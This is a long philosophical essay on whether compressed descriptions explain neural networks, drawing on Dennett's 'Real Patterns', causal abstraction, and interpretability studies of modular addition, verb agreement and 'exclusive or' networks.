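Researchers can also delete whatever a description leaves out and test the network without it. If the network then performs better, that would seem the clearest case of true noise. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* with a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. They had worked out that it turns each number into angles, as if on a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It then scores the possible answers with a wave that peaks at the right one.

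A single wave can't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. With one of the network's frequencies, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With another, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the waves makes the right answer stand out. The main network uses five frequencies, and a sum of five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in its roughly 1.4 million scores (113 for each of 12,769 pairs of numbers).

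Nanda and colleagues then deleted every part of the scores outside the five frequencies. The network's loss, which is lower when it gives the right answer a higher probability, fell by 70%. In four networks trained from other random starting points, it fell by 70% to 74%. Deleting their key frequencies instead made these four networks do worse than chance.

The improvement was in the loss, since accuracy was already close to 100%. The probability of the right answer rose from about 99.999976% to 99.999993%. This is good evidence that the leftover didn't help the network to add, but the leftover could still have a pattern, and someone who wants to predict the network's exact scores still has to describe the leftover.

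Deleting the leftover did raise accuracy earlier in training, when accuracy still had room to rise. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and at first memorized their answers, so it did badly on the rest. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the waves grew gradually while performance on new pairs hardly changed. During this period, a copy of the network restricted to the five frequencies did better on new pairs than the whole network.

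At that stage the leftover error included the memorized answers. Someone who describes the network as an adding machine would count these as noise, but they explained why the network was right on the training pairs. The training set separated the inputs that the description fit well from those it fit poorly. If the training pairs were chosen at random, specifying them takes about 11,000 bits, so splitting the inputs would not have produced a short rule, even though the errors had a simple cause.

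*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that later researchers explained the change from memorizing to generalizing as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. From this they correctly predicted that a network could also go back to memorizing. They could not have made that prediction if they had dismissed the memorized part as noise.

The five waves didn't complete the account either. Nanda and colleagues could replace 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%. But they hadn't explained how the layer produces the outputs that the five-wave account needs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out this gap and explains the layer as doing a form of numerical integration, which finds an area by adding up thin slices. Others had already described the layer by working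 through every possible input, but that description, like a bit map, left no errors and saved no bits.

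## Does compressing a network's behaviour explain it?

Few people would say that working through every possible input explains a network, perhaps because doing so doesn't shorten the record of what the network does. If that is the reason, explanation is a kind of compression, and a description that passes Dennett's test explains a network to the extent that it shortens that record.

### Explanation as unification

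Philosophers of science had a version of this idea before Dennett's article. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that a scientific explanation reduces the number of facts we have to accept as given. For example, the pressure of a gas, the speed at which it spreads and the heat needed to warm it once seemed separate facts, but all three follow from the same assumptions if a gas is made of molecules that obey Newton's laws. In 1981, Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead, so that the best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

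Kitcher saw that a pattern can be too easy to apply. "God wanted it, and what God wants happens" fits every event, so this one pattern would cover all of history. The pattern is short, but it saves no bits, because the sender still has to state what God wanted on each occasion, which takes as many bits as listing the events.

Daniel Wilkenfeld was the first to explicitly bring compression into the philosophy of understanding, as Queloz and Beckmann point out in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026). In his 2019 account, a person understands something to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a short description.

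In research on networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use compression to choose between rival explanations. They want an explanation to be hard to vary, so that no small change improves it, and they measure this by

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and complexity is the explanation's length. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is minus the number of bits needed to send the data given the explanation. The whole expression is therefore the negative of the description length from Dennett's test. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit reduces that length.

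Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think compressing a network's behaviour is enough to explain it. For them, a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, make predictions that could fail, and follow a chain of causes from beginning to end. They consider how simple an explanation is only after it meets these conditions. The full record of a network's calculation on one input meets them all, so they count it as a valid explanation, but a poor one because it compresses nothing.

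### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's catalog of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of observations into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten the catalog by rewriting it in shorthand, but only Kepler's version adds to our understanding of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression" is wrong if it means the two are identical.

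In their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related that is good enough to make predictions. We don't need to store what we can predict, so understanding makes compression possible. But the same data can contain several kinds of structure, and compression may use any of them. Kepler used regularities in how planets move, while the stenographer uses regularities in how Brahe wrote. The shorthand would shorten other catalogs in the same notation, but it wouldn't help predict where Venus will be next month.

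A short code for a network's activations may reflect the steps of the network's calculation, or only regularities in the text researchers fed it. The number of bits saved could be the same in both cases.

Queloz and Beckmann also change the sum that a good model should minimize:

L(future data | M) + λ × L(M)

Unlike Dennett's sum, this measure counts errors on future data. It also multiplies the length of the rule by a weight, λ, which is higher when simplicity matters more. Suppose one description of a network has a rule of 100 bits and leaves 400 bits of error, while another has a rule of 300 bits and leaves 150. With λ = 1 the totals are 500 and 450, so the longer rule is better, but with λ = 2 they are 600 and 750, so the shorter one is.

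They argue that people's need for models they can remember, demonstrate and teach pushes human understanding towards simplicity. Training that rewards only accurate prediction lacks this pressure, so it tends to produce what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

A very short rule can also make the descriptions that use it much longer. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single symbol that means "not both", but "A or B" then takes seven symbols instead of three, not counting brackets. Likewise, multiplication, addition and one simple function are enough to describe everything that many networks do, but the description of any particular calculation in those terms is enormous.

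### Compression without explanation

A sharp fall in a barometer predicts a storm. Suppose storms come on one day in five, so an efficient list of a year's storms takes 264 bits. The rule "a storm follows a sharp fall" takes, say, 50 bits, and if it is wrong on 5% of days, the exceptions take another 105. Someone with the barometer readings can then rebuild the list from 155 bits. The pattern is real, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Low air pressure causes both, so moving the needle by hand wouldn't cause a storm.

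Compression can't show which way an explanation runs, because it works equally well in both directions. With the best codes, knowing the barometer readings shortens the list of storms by as many bits, on average, as knowing the storms shortens the list of readings. But explanation runs only one way, from the air pressure to the reading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar example, in which a shark attack lets us predict with 85% confidence that ice cream sales will be above average. Hot weather could account for both.

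Epicycles raise a different problem. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one. With enough circles we can approximate any path as closely as we like, so the fit is no evidence about how planets really move. Futrell and Mahowald report that some linguists make the same objection to language models, arguing that if a neural network can approximate any pattern, its success with language is uninformative.

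The objection leaves out the number of circles required. Describing a patternless path with circles takes about as many numbers as listing its positions. Each planet's path can be described with only a few circles, so it has a real pattern. Seen from the Earth, a planet's motion is roughly a combination of two circular motions, its own and the Earth's. Ptolemy's scheme is wrong about the causes. It gives each of the five planets known at the time a circle that turns once a year, while a scheme centred on the Sun has only a single yearly motion of the Earth. So if we describe all five planets together, the better explanation is also shorter, as Friedman and Kitcher would expect.

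We can test language models in a similar way. If they could fit anything equally easily, they would learn any language as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they wrote with Kallini and others, which tested variants of English that break constraints human languages seem to obey. Every variant was harder for the models to learn than English. The models' success with English is therefore informative, but it doesn't follow that a language model explains English.

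If a language model gives a word probability p, the word takes log2(1/p) bits to send, so a good predictor of text is also a good compressor. With GPT-2's probabilities, "The ancient crustaceans expired" takes about 55 bits. The ungrammatical "Snails died the old" takes about 49, because its words are more common. Word frequency, plausibility and grammar all affect the number of bits, so we can't infer a theory of grammar from it.

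Futrell and Mahowald, who give this example, agree that language models are not a complete theory of language, but value them as model systems in which linguists can study how a grammar might be learned and stored. Resnik (2026) thinks even this goes too far, arguing in the commentary *Are Language Models Models?* that language models are good candidates for tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case.

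### Patterns that we can manipulate

Researchers look for grammar in GPT-2 by changing one thing at a time, such as *is* to *are*, and comparing the probabilities, so that the effects of word frequency don't hide it. The philosopher James Woodward based a general account of explanation on manipulation. Roughly, X helps to explain Y if an intervention that changes X, and affects Y only through X, would change Y. By this test, air pressure helps to explain storms but a barometer reading does not.

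A footnote in *Real Patterns* connects patterns with causes in much the same way. Some readers of a draft had taken Dennett to mean that beliefs, being only patterns, have no causal powers. He replies that finding a predictive pattern of the right sort is finding a causal power, which we can test by manipulating variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Differences in what passers-by take the sign to mean predict the crowd better than differences in its color or lettering, so meaning is the right level at which to explain the crowd.

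By "of the right sort", Dennett means regularities that persist because they are good design, such as rules of sound reasoning. A barometer reading is also part of a predictive pattern, but it doesn't affect the weather. The bit map test can't distinguish these cases, but changing the sign or moving the needle can. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* similarly argues that the beliefs we attribute to people are real causes in the interventionist sense, although they need not be brain states.

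Geiger and colleagues apply Woodward's account of explanation to computation. They hold that a computational explanation identifies what makes a difference to the result, lets us say what would happen if things were different, and gives us some control over the system. They use causal abstraction, the match between interventions on a description and on a network, to explain when a system carries out a given computation.

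They add that a description can pass this test and still explain little, because we rarely care about only one fixed set of inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. We explain this by supposing that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails, the description was at best true of a narrower ability.

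### When lower-level detail adds nothing

Woodward also considers when an explanation can safely leave out detail. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color did cause the peck, but citing it as the cause suggests that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at crimson. "Red" is proportional to the effect because it is just specific enough to separate the cases in which the pigeon pecks from those in which it doesn't. Similarly, a particular list of 768 activations may have made the adding network output 12, but many other lists would have done the same.

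Conditional irrelevance is a related idea. Given the value of a high-level variable, lower-level detail is irrelevant to an effect if changing the detail while keeping that value fixed leaves the effect the same. In the adding network, eight pairs of numbers have the sum 9, from 1 + 8 to 8 + 1, and each pair may produce different activations. Suppose we copy the activations for S from each of the eight pairs in turn into a run whose third number is 3. If the output is 12 every time, the choice of pair makes no difference to the output once we know that S is 9.

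A description can fail this test in two ways that lower its IIA equally. If the eight outputs vary, the detail matters, and the description needs another variable, as in the logic puzzle Li and colleagues studied. If all eight outputs are 13, the detail is irrelevant but the rule is wrong, so we can correct it without describing the network at a lower level.

Manipulating a network shows which differences matter to the result. Among the descriptions that keep those differences, a shorter one leaves out more irrelevant detail, so compression contributes to explanation.

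### An accurate probe and a less accurate description

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. To see how a probe can mislead, imagine a language model that always chooses *is* or *are* to agree with the subject. Half of its test sentences have plural subjects. Researchers find two directions in the 768 activations of one layer.

- Along direction P, a probe can tell whether the subject is singular or plural in 99% of sentences. But replacing the activation along P with its value from another sentence never changes the verb.
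- For direction Q, the description is "Q holds the number of the subject, and the verb follows Q". It predicts the verb in 80% of swaps between a singular sentence and a plural one.

These figures are invented, and so are the savings that follow from them. As in the logic puzzle, specifying a direction takes 6,144 bits.

| | Probe on P | Description of Q |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Number of the subject in each sentence | Verb after each swap |
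| Error rate | 1% | 20% |
| Saved per item (bits) | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Items needed to pay for the direction | 6,700 | 22,100 |
| Swaps that change the verb | None | 80% |

Both are real patterns, given enough data. The probe's pattern is much stronger, but it relates sentences to activations and doesn't explain the model's choice of verb. The weaker pattern at least partly explains that choice, because changing Q usually changes the verb.

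Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to be wrong. P carries the information, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. Q meets all three. If we set Q to "plural" in a sentence with a singular subject, Q is wrong about the subject, and the model usually chooses the wrong verb.

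The patterns compress different data, so comparing them may seem unfair. Suppose instead that the data are the verbs after swaps in both cases. "The verb follows P" is now always wrong, but "changing P makes no difference" is always right and saves one bit per swap, more than three times as much as the description of Q. So even when the data come from interventions, the statement that saves more bits can fail to be the explanation. It is correct about what would happen if P were different, and it gives researchers a reason to look elsewhere, but to explain the verb they need to find something the verb depends on.

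The swaps don't rule out that the model stores the subject's number in two places and needs only one, in which case changing either alone would have no effect. Researchers could check this by changing both at once. Even if P explains nothing about the verb, it might explain how the model does another task, such as choosing between *it* and *they* later in the text.

### Can a false description explain?

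Strictly speaking, "the verb follows Q" is false, because it fails in 20% of swaps. The sciences rely on many such falsehoods. Dennett quotes a reviewer, Peter Smith, who points out that the Earth and the Moon don't attract each other as two points would, but treating them as points is good enough for many calculations.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that scientists keep using idealisations like this even after they find something more accurate. Most of what scientists study has many causes acting at once. A model that is false because it ignores all but one of them can give a better understanding of that one than a model that includes everything.

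Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that better prediction doesn't always bring better understanding. In studies of the motor cortex and the visual system, neural networks can predict the brain's activity more accurately than simpler models, but they give scientists less understanding of it. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't always require a true theory.

The same trade-off arises when we want to explain the network itself. We can use its weights to predict the result of every swap, and we can change any weight and calculate the consequences. The weights therefore let us answer all the interventionist's questions better than an 80% description does. If we still prefer the description as an explanation, it must be because it is short and leaves out detail that mostly makes no difference.

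Geiger and colleagues raise a case in which the less accurate description might be the better explanation. A network decides, as the child did, whether two pairs match in the same way, but it treats one mismatched pair as matching. A description that included this exception would fit perfectly. The plain description fits less well, but it is simpler and may be a better guide to new cases. It also lets us say that the network made a mistake about that pair, whereas under the perfect description the network did exactly what it was supposed to do.

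Some useful falsehoods, however, don't explain anything. "A falling barometer brings storms" may predict storms well, but it doesn't explain them, because the barometer has no effect on whether a storm comes. "The verb follows Q" is right that Q makes a difference and wrong only in suggesting that nothing else does. An idealisation of this kind can explain an effect if what it ignores has little influence on that effect. Treating the Earth and the Moon as points explains the Moon's orbit fairly well but can't explain the tides, which arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

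Someone who thinks only truths explain can reply that the real explanation is a true statement close to the false one, namely that the verb follows Q in 80% of swaps. We can always supply such a statement for a network by measuring the error rate, so this dispute makes little practical difference. But to explain why the model chose *are* in one particular sentence, we need to know whether Q decided the verb there, and the 80% figure can't settle that.

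## Does the test admit too many descriptions?

The probe on P and the description of Q both pass Dennett's test, though only Q helps to explain the verb. Much worse descriptions pass too. In frame B, bar code and its 90 exceptions take 472 bits. Suppose we randomly pick 40 of the dots that bar code gets right and extend the rule to give them the opposite color. The longer rule takes about 286 bits and gets 130 dots wrong, and listing those takes another 536 bits. The total is 822 bits, still fewer than the 900 in the bit map.

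Dennett holds that any description that improves on the bit map describes a real pattern. There are more than 2^220 ways to pick the 40 dots, so frame B contains at least that many real patterns, and nearly all of them are bar code with mistakes added.

### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister goes further and argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He treats a pattern as any string of numbers as long as the dataset. If we subtract it from the data, whatever is left is the noise:

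data = pattern + noise

Since this works for every possible string, we can divide a dataset into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways.

Scientists often divide the same data into pattern and noise in several ways. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. Tides, currents and winds add smaller differences. Listing heights to the nearest 10 centimetres over a range of 20 kilometres takes about 17.6 bits per place. If the heights span only 150 metres once we allow for the Earth's overall shape, listing them takes about 10.6 bits. The crudest pattern, the Earth's overall shape, therefore saves about 7 bits per place, although it can be wrong by tens of metres.

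These patterns all have known causes. McAllister asks how we could tell them from patterns that correspond to nothing in the world. He rules out answers that assume we already know what the world contains, or that separate the two kinds of pattern by our own interests or conventions.

McAllister rejects both projectibility and economy of description as criteria for real patterns. A pattern is projectible if it holds for new cases. If a pattern has 25% noise in one dataset and 40% in the next, McAllister replies that it is still there in the new data, and we have only learned that it is noisier than we thought. If we pooled every observation that scientists have ever made, every pattern would be present at some noise level, and the order in which we had found those levels wouldn't matter. He rejects economy of description because it depends on how much noise the data happen to contain.

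His positive argument is that the world causes the whole dataset, so some of the dataset's causes must be responsible for each component. Noise often turns out to have a cause worth studying. Astronomers observing stars from the ground ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere left in the stars' spectra. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

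This argument fails for components that we bring to the data ourselves. Suppose we repeat the digits of a telephone number along a list of sea heights and subtract them. The remainder contains the same digits with a minus sign, so they cancel when we add the two parts. The digits are in the pattern because we chose them, not because the sea caused them. The remainder is also as irregular as the heights were, so stating the telephone number and the remainder takes slightly more bits than listing the heights, and the pattern fails Dennett's test. The ozone lines, by contrast, can shorten the record because they recur in one spectrum after another.

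McAllister is right that a noise limit of 25% or 40% would be arbitrary. A limit at chance level avoids this problem, but a great many patterns do better than chance.

### Two interpreters of one person

Dennett accepts that several patterns can be equally real in the same data. In his example, two gamblers, Jones and Brown, try to predict what Ella will do by attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Often they agree and are right. When they agree and are wrong, both treat the error as noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does. If there is no pattern in who wins, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own account.

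The disagreements can be serious. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself, and Jones that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Someone who studied her closely in the last seconds would find evidence for Brown's prediction, but only by using more detail than either account contains. Dennett concludes that both accounts could be compact and reliable over the long run yet disagree about crucial cases, and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

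The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because the two scales never lead to different bets. In a footnote, he describes two people who agree exactly about what a device will do, but each takes it for a different Turing machine. Both say it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

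Dennett doesn't think all interpretations are equally good. An interpreter who has to keep inventing odd beliefs for Ella to save a prediction is wrong.

Even when nothing can decide between two patterns, we may do better by keeping both. Suppose Jones and Brown each have a 50-bit rule for a frame of 900 dots. Each rule gets 10% of the dots wrong, and their errors are independent. Describing the frame with either rule alone takes 472 bits. The rules disagree on about 162 dots, and the sender needs one bit for each of these to say which rule is right. They agree on the other 738, where both are wrong on about 9, and listing those errors takes 70 bits. Using both rules therefore takes about 332 bits, including 100 for the rules themselves. The receiver also learns which dots each rule is likely to get right, since the rules are almost 99% reliable where they agree and each is right only half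 the time where they don't.

The philosopher Richard Rorty considered patterns less real than Dennett did. On his view, as Dennett presents it, the pattern of beliefs exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Rorty could say that talk of beliefs seems to succeed only because its users keep encouraging one another. Dennett answers that we sometimes have to explain success by accuracy. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are. Rorty would also have to explain how the popularity of belief talk differs from that of astrology, whose patterns nobody has got rich by betting on. This reply rules out patterns that never beat chance, but it doesn't help us choose between Jones and Brown, because both win money.

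### Projectible, not redundant, easy to interpret

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to keep too many patterns from counting as real. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) they require a real pattern to be projectible. It must also carry information about something in a form that takes less computation than the bit map, and no other real pattern may yield the same thing with less computation. Ladyman has since described real patterns more simply as the ones we can't do without when we predict and explain.

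Logical depth measures computation by the number of steps that the shortest program for some data takes to produce it. A row of 900 black dots has little depth, because its program is short and quick. Static also has little depth, because its shortest program just copies it out. A late stage of the Life grid that plays chess is probably deep. Conway's law and the starting grid determine it, but applying the law to ten trillion cells for 100,000 ticks takes 10^18 steps.

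McAllister objects that the ban on redundancy leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think that only one pattern has a cause. On his reading, the sea heights could not contain the effects of both the Earth's rotation and its uneven mass. He adds that Ladyman and Ross use current physics to decide which computations are possible, and so assume part of what they want to find out.

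Suñé and Martínez (2021) argue in *Real Patterns and Indispensability* that the ban also lets in patterns it should exclude. Like most writers, they measure patterns by the length of the shortest program instead of by depth. Their example is a 1,200-megabyte dataset made of the same random 600 megabytes written twice. Anyone who knows the first 200 megabytes of the repeated part needs only about 400 more to rebuild everything, so those 200 are a real pattern. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to them, the padded pattern carries no more information about the dataset. But no string under 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole dataset, so no shorter pattern makes the padded one redundant by the 2007 definition.

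Their own definition compares patterns by what they contribute to a description. Let K(D | P) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D when it can use P. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

P is shorter, and once we have P, adding Q saves nothing. A pattern is real if it carries information about some dataset and isn't dispensable for that dataset.

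This definition removes the 2^220 spoiled versions of bar code in frame B, because adding a random list of 40 wrong dots to bar code makes the description longer without helping to describe the frame. But it keeps both Jones's rule and Brown's in frame E, because Brown's rule adds information to Jones's, and Jones's is shorter.

A contrived dataset can still make any pattern real. If we write a random string twice, that string becomes indispensable for describing the result. Suñé and Martínez therefore count only datasets that come from actual research. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, doesn't regard such examples as a defect, because the bare definition of a pattern was never meant for deciding which particular patterns we should accept.

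As the Santa Fe Institute reports it, Millhouse's proposal grades patterns by how complex an interpretation they need instead of excluding any. It measures complexity by the length of the program that translates the system's states into the pattern's terms. For example, we could read a chess game into any changing grid by listing which move each successive state stands for. If each turn offers 30 legal moves, an 80-move game takes about 390 bits to write down, so the list needs at least that many. For a grid that really plays chess, the translation stays the same length however many games it plays.

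### Any algorithm in any network

For a network, the alignment map does the interpreting, and Sun and Toneva point out that more than one map can link the same network to the same description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much stronger result. If researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any algorithm to any network with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

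- We can number the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations make the network give that answer.
- The network has a unit for each variable, in an order that fits the algorithm, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers to ordinary inputs.

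Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by adding x and y first, and we want to "show" that it adds y and z first. The input (1, 2, 3) produces activations that no other input produces, so they identify the input. The map sets one coordinate to y + z, which is 5, and uses the others to encode which input it was.

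Now we swap in the value 17 from the source (4, 7, 10). No ordinary input combines (1, 2, 3) with a sum of 17, so the map can translate this combination back into any activations that aren't already in use. The description predicts 1 + 17 = 18, and some activations make the network output 18, so we can choose a map that gives those. If we do the same for every combination, the false description predicts every swap, because the map does the calculation and the network only turns the result into an answer.

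The theorem shows that such a map exists, and the experiments tested whether training can find one. In the first task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs are alike, as in the example of the child, and it did so almost perfectly. The IIA of the description "it checks each pair and compares the results" fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a more flexible, non-linear map. Whether the variables seem hard to find in the third layer therefore depends on which map is used. The flexible map even reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network.

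A false-looking description can be hard to fit, though. The description "The network copies the first item and then works out the answer in one step" stayed near 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small to use it.

The second task used sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The description had one variable, which recorded whether the person who acts in the second part of the sentence was named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet a non-linear map achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, which cannot do the task. For the largest model, the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of a linear map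 rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues feel that this favors linear maps, but admit that they can't justify it formally. If we insist on linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found one in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols.

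*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can produce false matches, by linking causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Charging for the map and testing new inputs

Following the repairs from the general debate, we could block these cases by counting the bits in the alignment map or by requiring the description to work on new inputs.

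Counting the map's bits makes trivial descriptions longer but doesn't exclude them. In the naming task, a correct prediction saves one bit if the two names are equally likely, so a map with a single direction offsets its 6,144 bits after 6,144 correctly predicted swaps. A non-linear map with a million 8-bit weights would need eight million. A hundred names can fill a single sentence frame in 19,800 ways, counting both orders, which gives 392 million pairs of base and source. The map would therefore save many times more bits than it uses, even on an untrained model.

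New inputs can be a harder test, depending on what is new about them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. Many of their other maps did well on sentences that weren't in the training data, but a map that has memorized names can handle new sentences about the same people. A low score on new names is evidence against the map but not necessarily against the algorithm, which may still fit with a simpler map.

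We can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and subtract its score. If the map scores 100% on both networks, the saving in bits comes from the map, and the description doesn't capture anything the network has learned. In the naming task, the most flexible maps fail this comparison, while linear maps pass because they did well only on the trained network.

The map in the proof, however, works for every input by construction, so it passes any test on new inputs. If the receiver has the network, the map also has a short description, which is to search for the input that produced the activations, run the algorithm on it, and find activations that give the algorithm's answer. If the receiver doesn't have the network, the map has to include the weights, which take 16 million bits in our earlier example. Millhouse's measure would then rank the description far below one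 whose map takes 49,152 bits.

If the receiver does have the network, only the running time counts against the map. There are about 10^70 possible sentences of 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the search may have to go through most of them. This is a good reason to consider logical depth as well as length, as Ladyman and Ross do. Any limit on running time is our own convention, as McAllister would object, but every practical limit excludes a search of 10^70 steps. The choice of limit matters in closer cases, such as the choice between a one-layer map and an eight-layer one.

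### Many explanations of one small network

Some descriptions remain tied even when they all use simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

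They first searched for circuits that still give every answer correctly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for units that carry its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 alignment maps with an IIA of 100%, including maps for both algorithms.

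Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

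Not all of these explanations conflict. If a gate's value is present in both the first and second hidden layers, swapping either one can change the answer in the same way, and two maps that place the gate in different layers are both right. A network may also compute the gates of two algorithms, in which case its explanations conflict only if each is taken to be complete. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a description can agree exactly with a network under interventions without fixing where the network represents each variable.

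The task also supplies very little data. With two inputs there are only four answers, which take four bits to list, so no explanation can compress them. An explanation with two gates also predicts the results of swaps. With a separate source for each gate, there are 64 possible swaps, so listing their results takes 64 bits. Méloux and colleagues count 56 ways to build "exclusive or" within their limit on depth. Choosing one takes about 6 bits, and choosing a set of hidden units for each gate takes about 12 more. We would also need bits to specify which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Any saving is small, and the differences between rival explanations are even smaller and could easily change if we stated the rules in another language.

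Méloux and colleagues reach a similar view of simplicity. They doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out any one explanation. Training the network to compute several logic gates at once was more effective, and significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

More interventions can also break a tie. IIA doesn't require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and Méloux and colleagues suggest a fuller use of causal abstraction would. The measure that Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues proposed a year later partly meets that requirement by scrambling those parts.

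The remaining ties are between descriptions of about the same length that either make the same predictions for every intervention we allow or make equally many errors in different places, as Jones's and Brown's descriptions of Ella do. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The tie doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict or control the network, because either description will do. But someone who wants to know which steps the network goes through can't choose between them without a new kind of intervention.

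## Must a real pattern match the network's internal mechanism?

Someone who asks which steps a network goes through wants more than a short description of its answers. Jerry Fodor similarly demanded that beliefs correspond to structures in the brain. By that standard, "the verb agrees with the subject" would be true of GPT-2 only if something inside the network carried out that rule.

### A clean original behind the noise

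Dennett uses the name "industrial-strength" realism for Fodor's view that the brain stores beliefs as formulas in a language of thought. On this view, as Dennett presents it, a hidden process produces the pattern in a pure form, and then performance errors, observation mistakes and other more or less random disturbances partly obscure it. When we watch people, we see the combined result. The bar-code frames fit this account exactly, because the program that printed them started from a perfect rule and added the noise afterwards.

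There are good reasons to expect a clean rule inside the network behind a noisy pattern. A pattern that holds for new cases needs an explanation. If GPT-2 prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject in thousands of new sentences, it would be a strange coincidence if nothing inside it kept track of the subject. A clean rule with some interference would explain both the successes and the failures.

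A clean original would also give "error" a definite meaning. Jones and Brown can't settle which of Ella's actions are noise because they disagree about what she believes. If her brain contained a list of beliefs, at most one of their accounts would match it, and noise would be whatever the hidden process didn't produce. Dennett's argument that such ties can last assumes that Fodor's explanation is wrong.

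### Bars without a rule for bars

Dennett grants that a clean process plus noise often explains scientific data, but he denies that it is the only possible explanation. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe on Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, in which a person reasons from a goal to an action. Anscombe thought the account would generally be absurd as a report of what goes on in people's minds. She found it interesting because it describes an order that is present whenever people act intentionally.

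Dennett printed a second set of frames to show how order can arise without a clean original. A program scatters black dots so that they are densest around five evenly spaced positions and thin out gradually on either side, which gives five blurred bands. It then repeatedly picks a vertical strip of three dots at random and gives the whole strip its majority color.

Three dots in a column that is 70% black have a black majority about 78% of the time, compared with about 22% in a column that is 30% black. Dark columns therefore get darker and light columns lighter, and the blurred bands turn into bars with fairly sharp edges, even though the program contains no instructions about edges or runs of ten dots.

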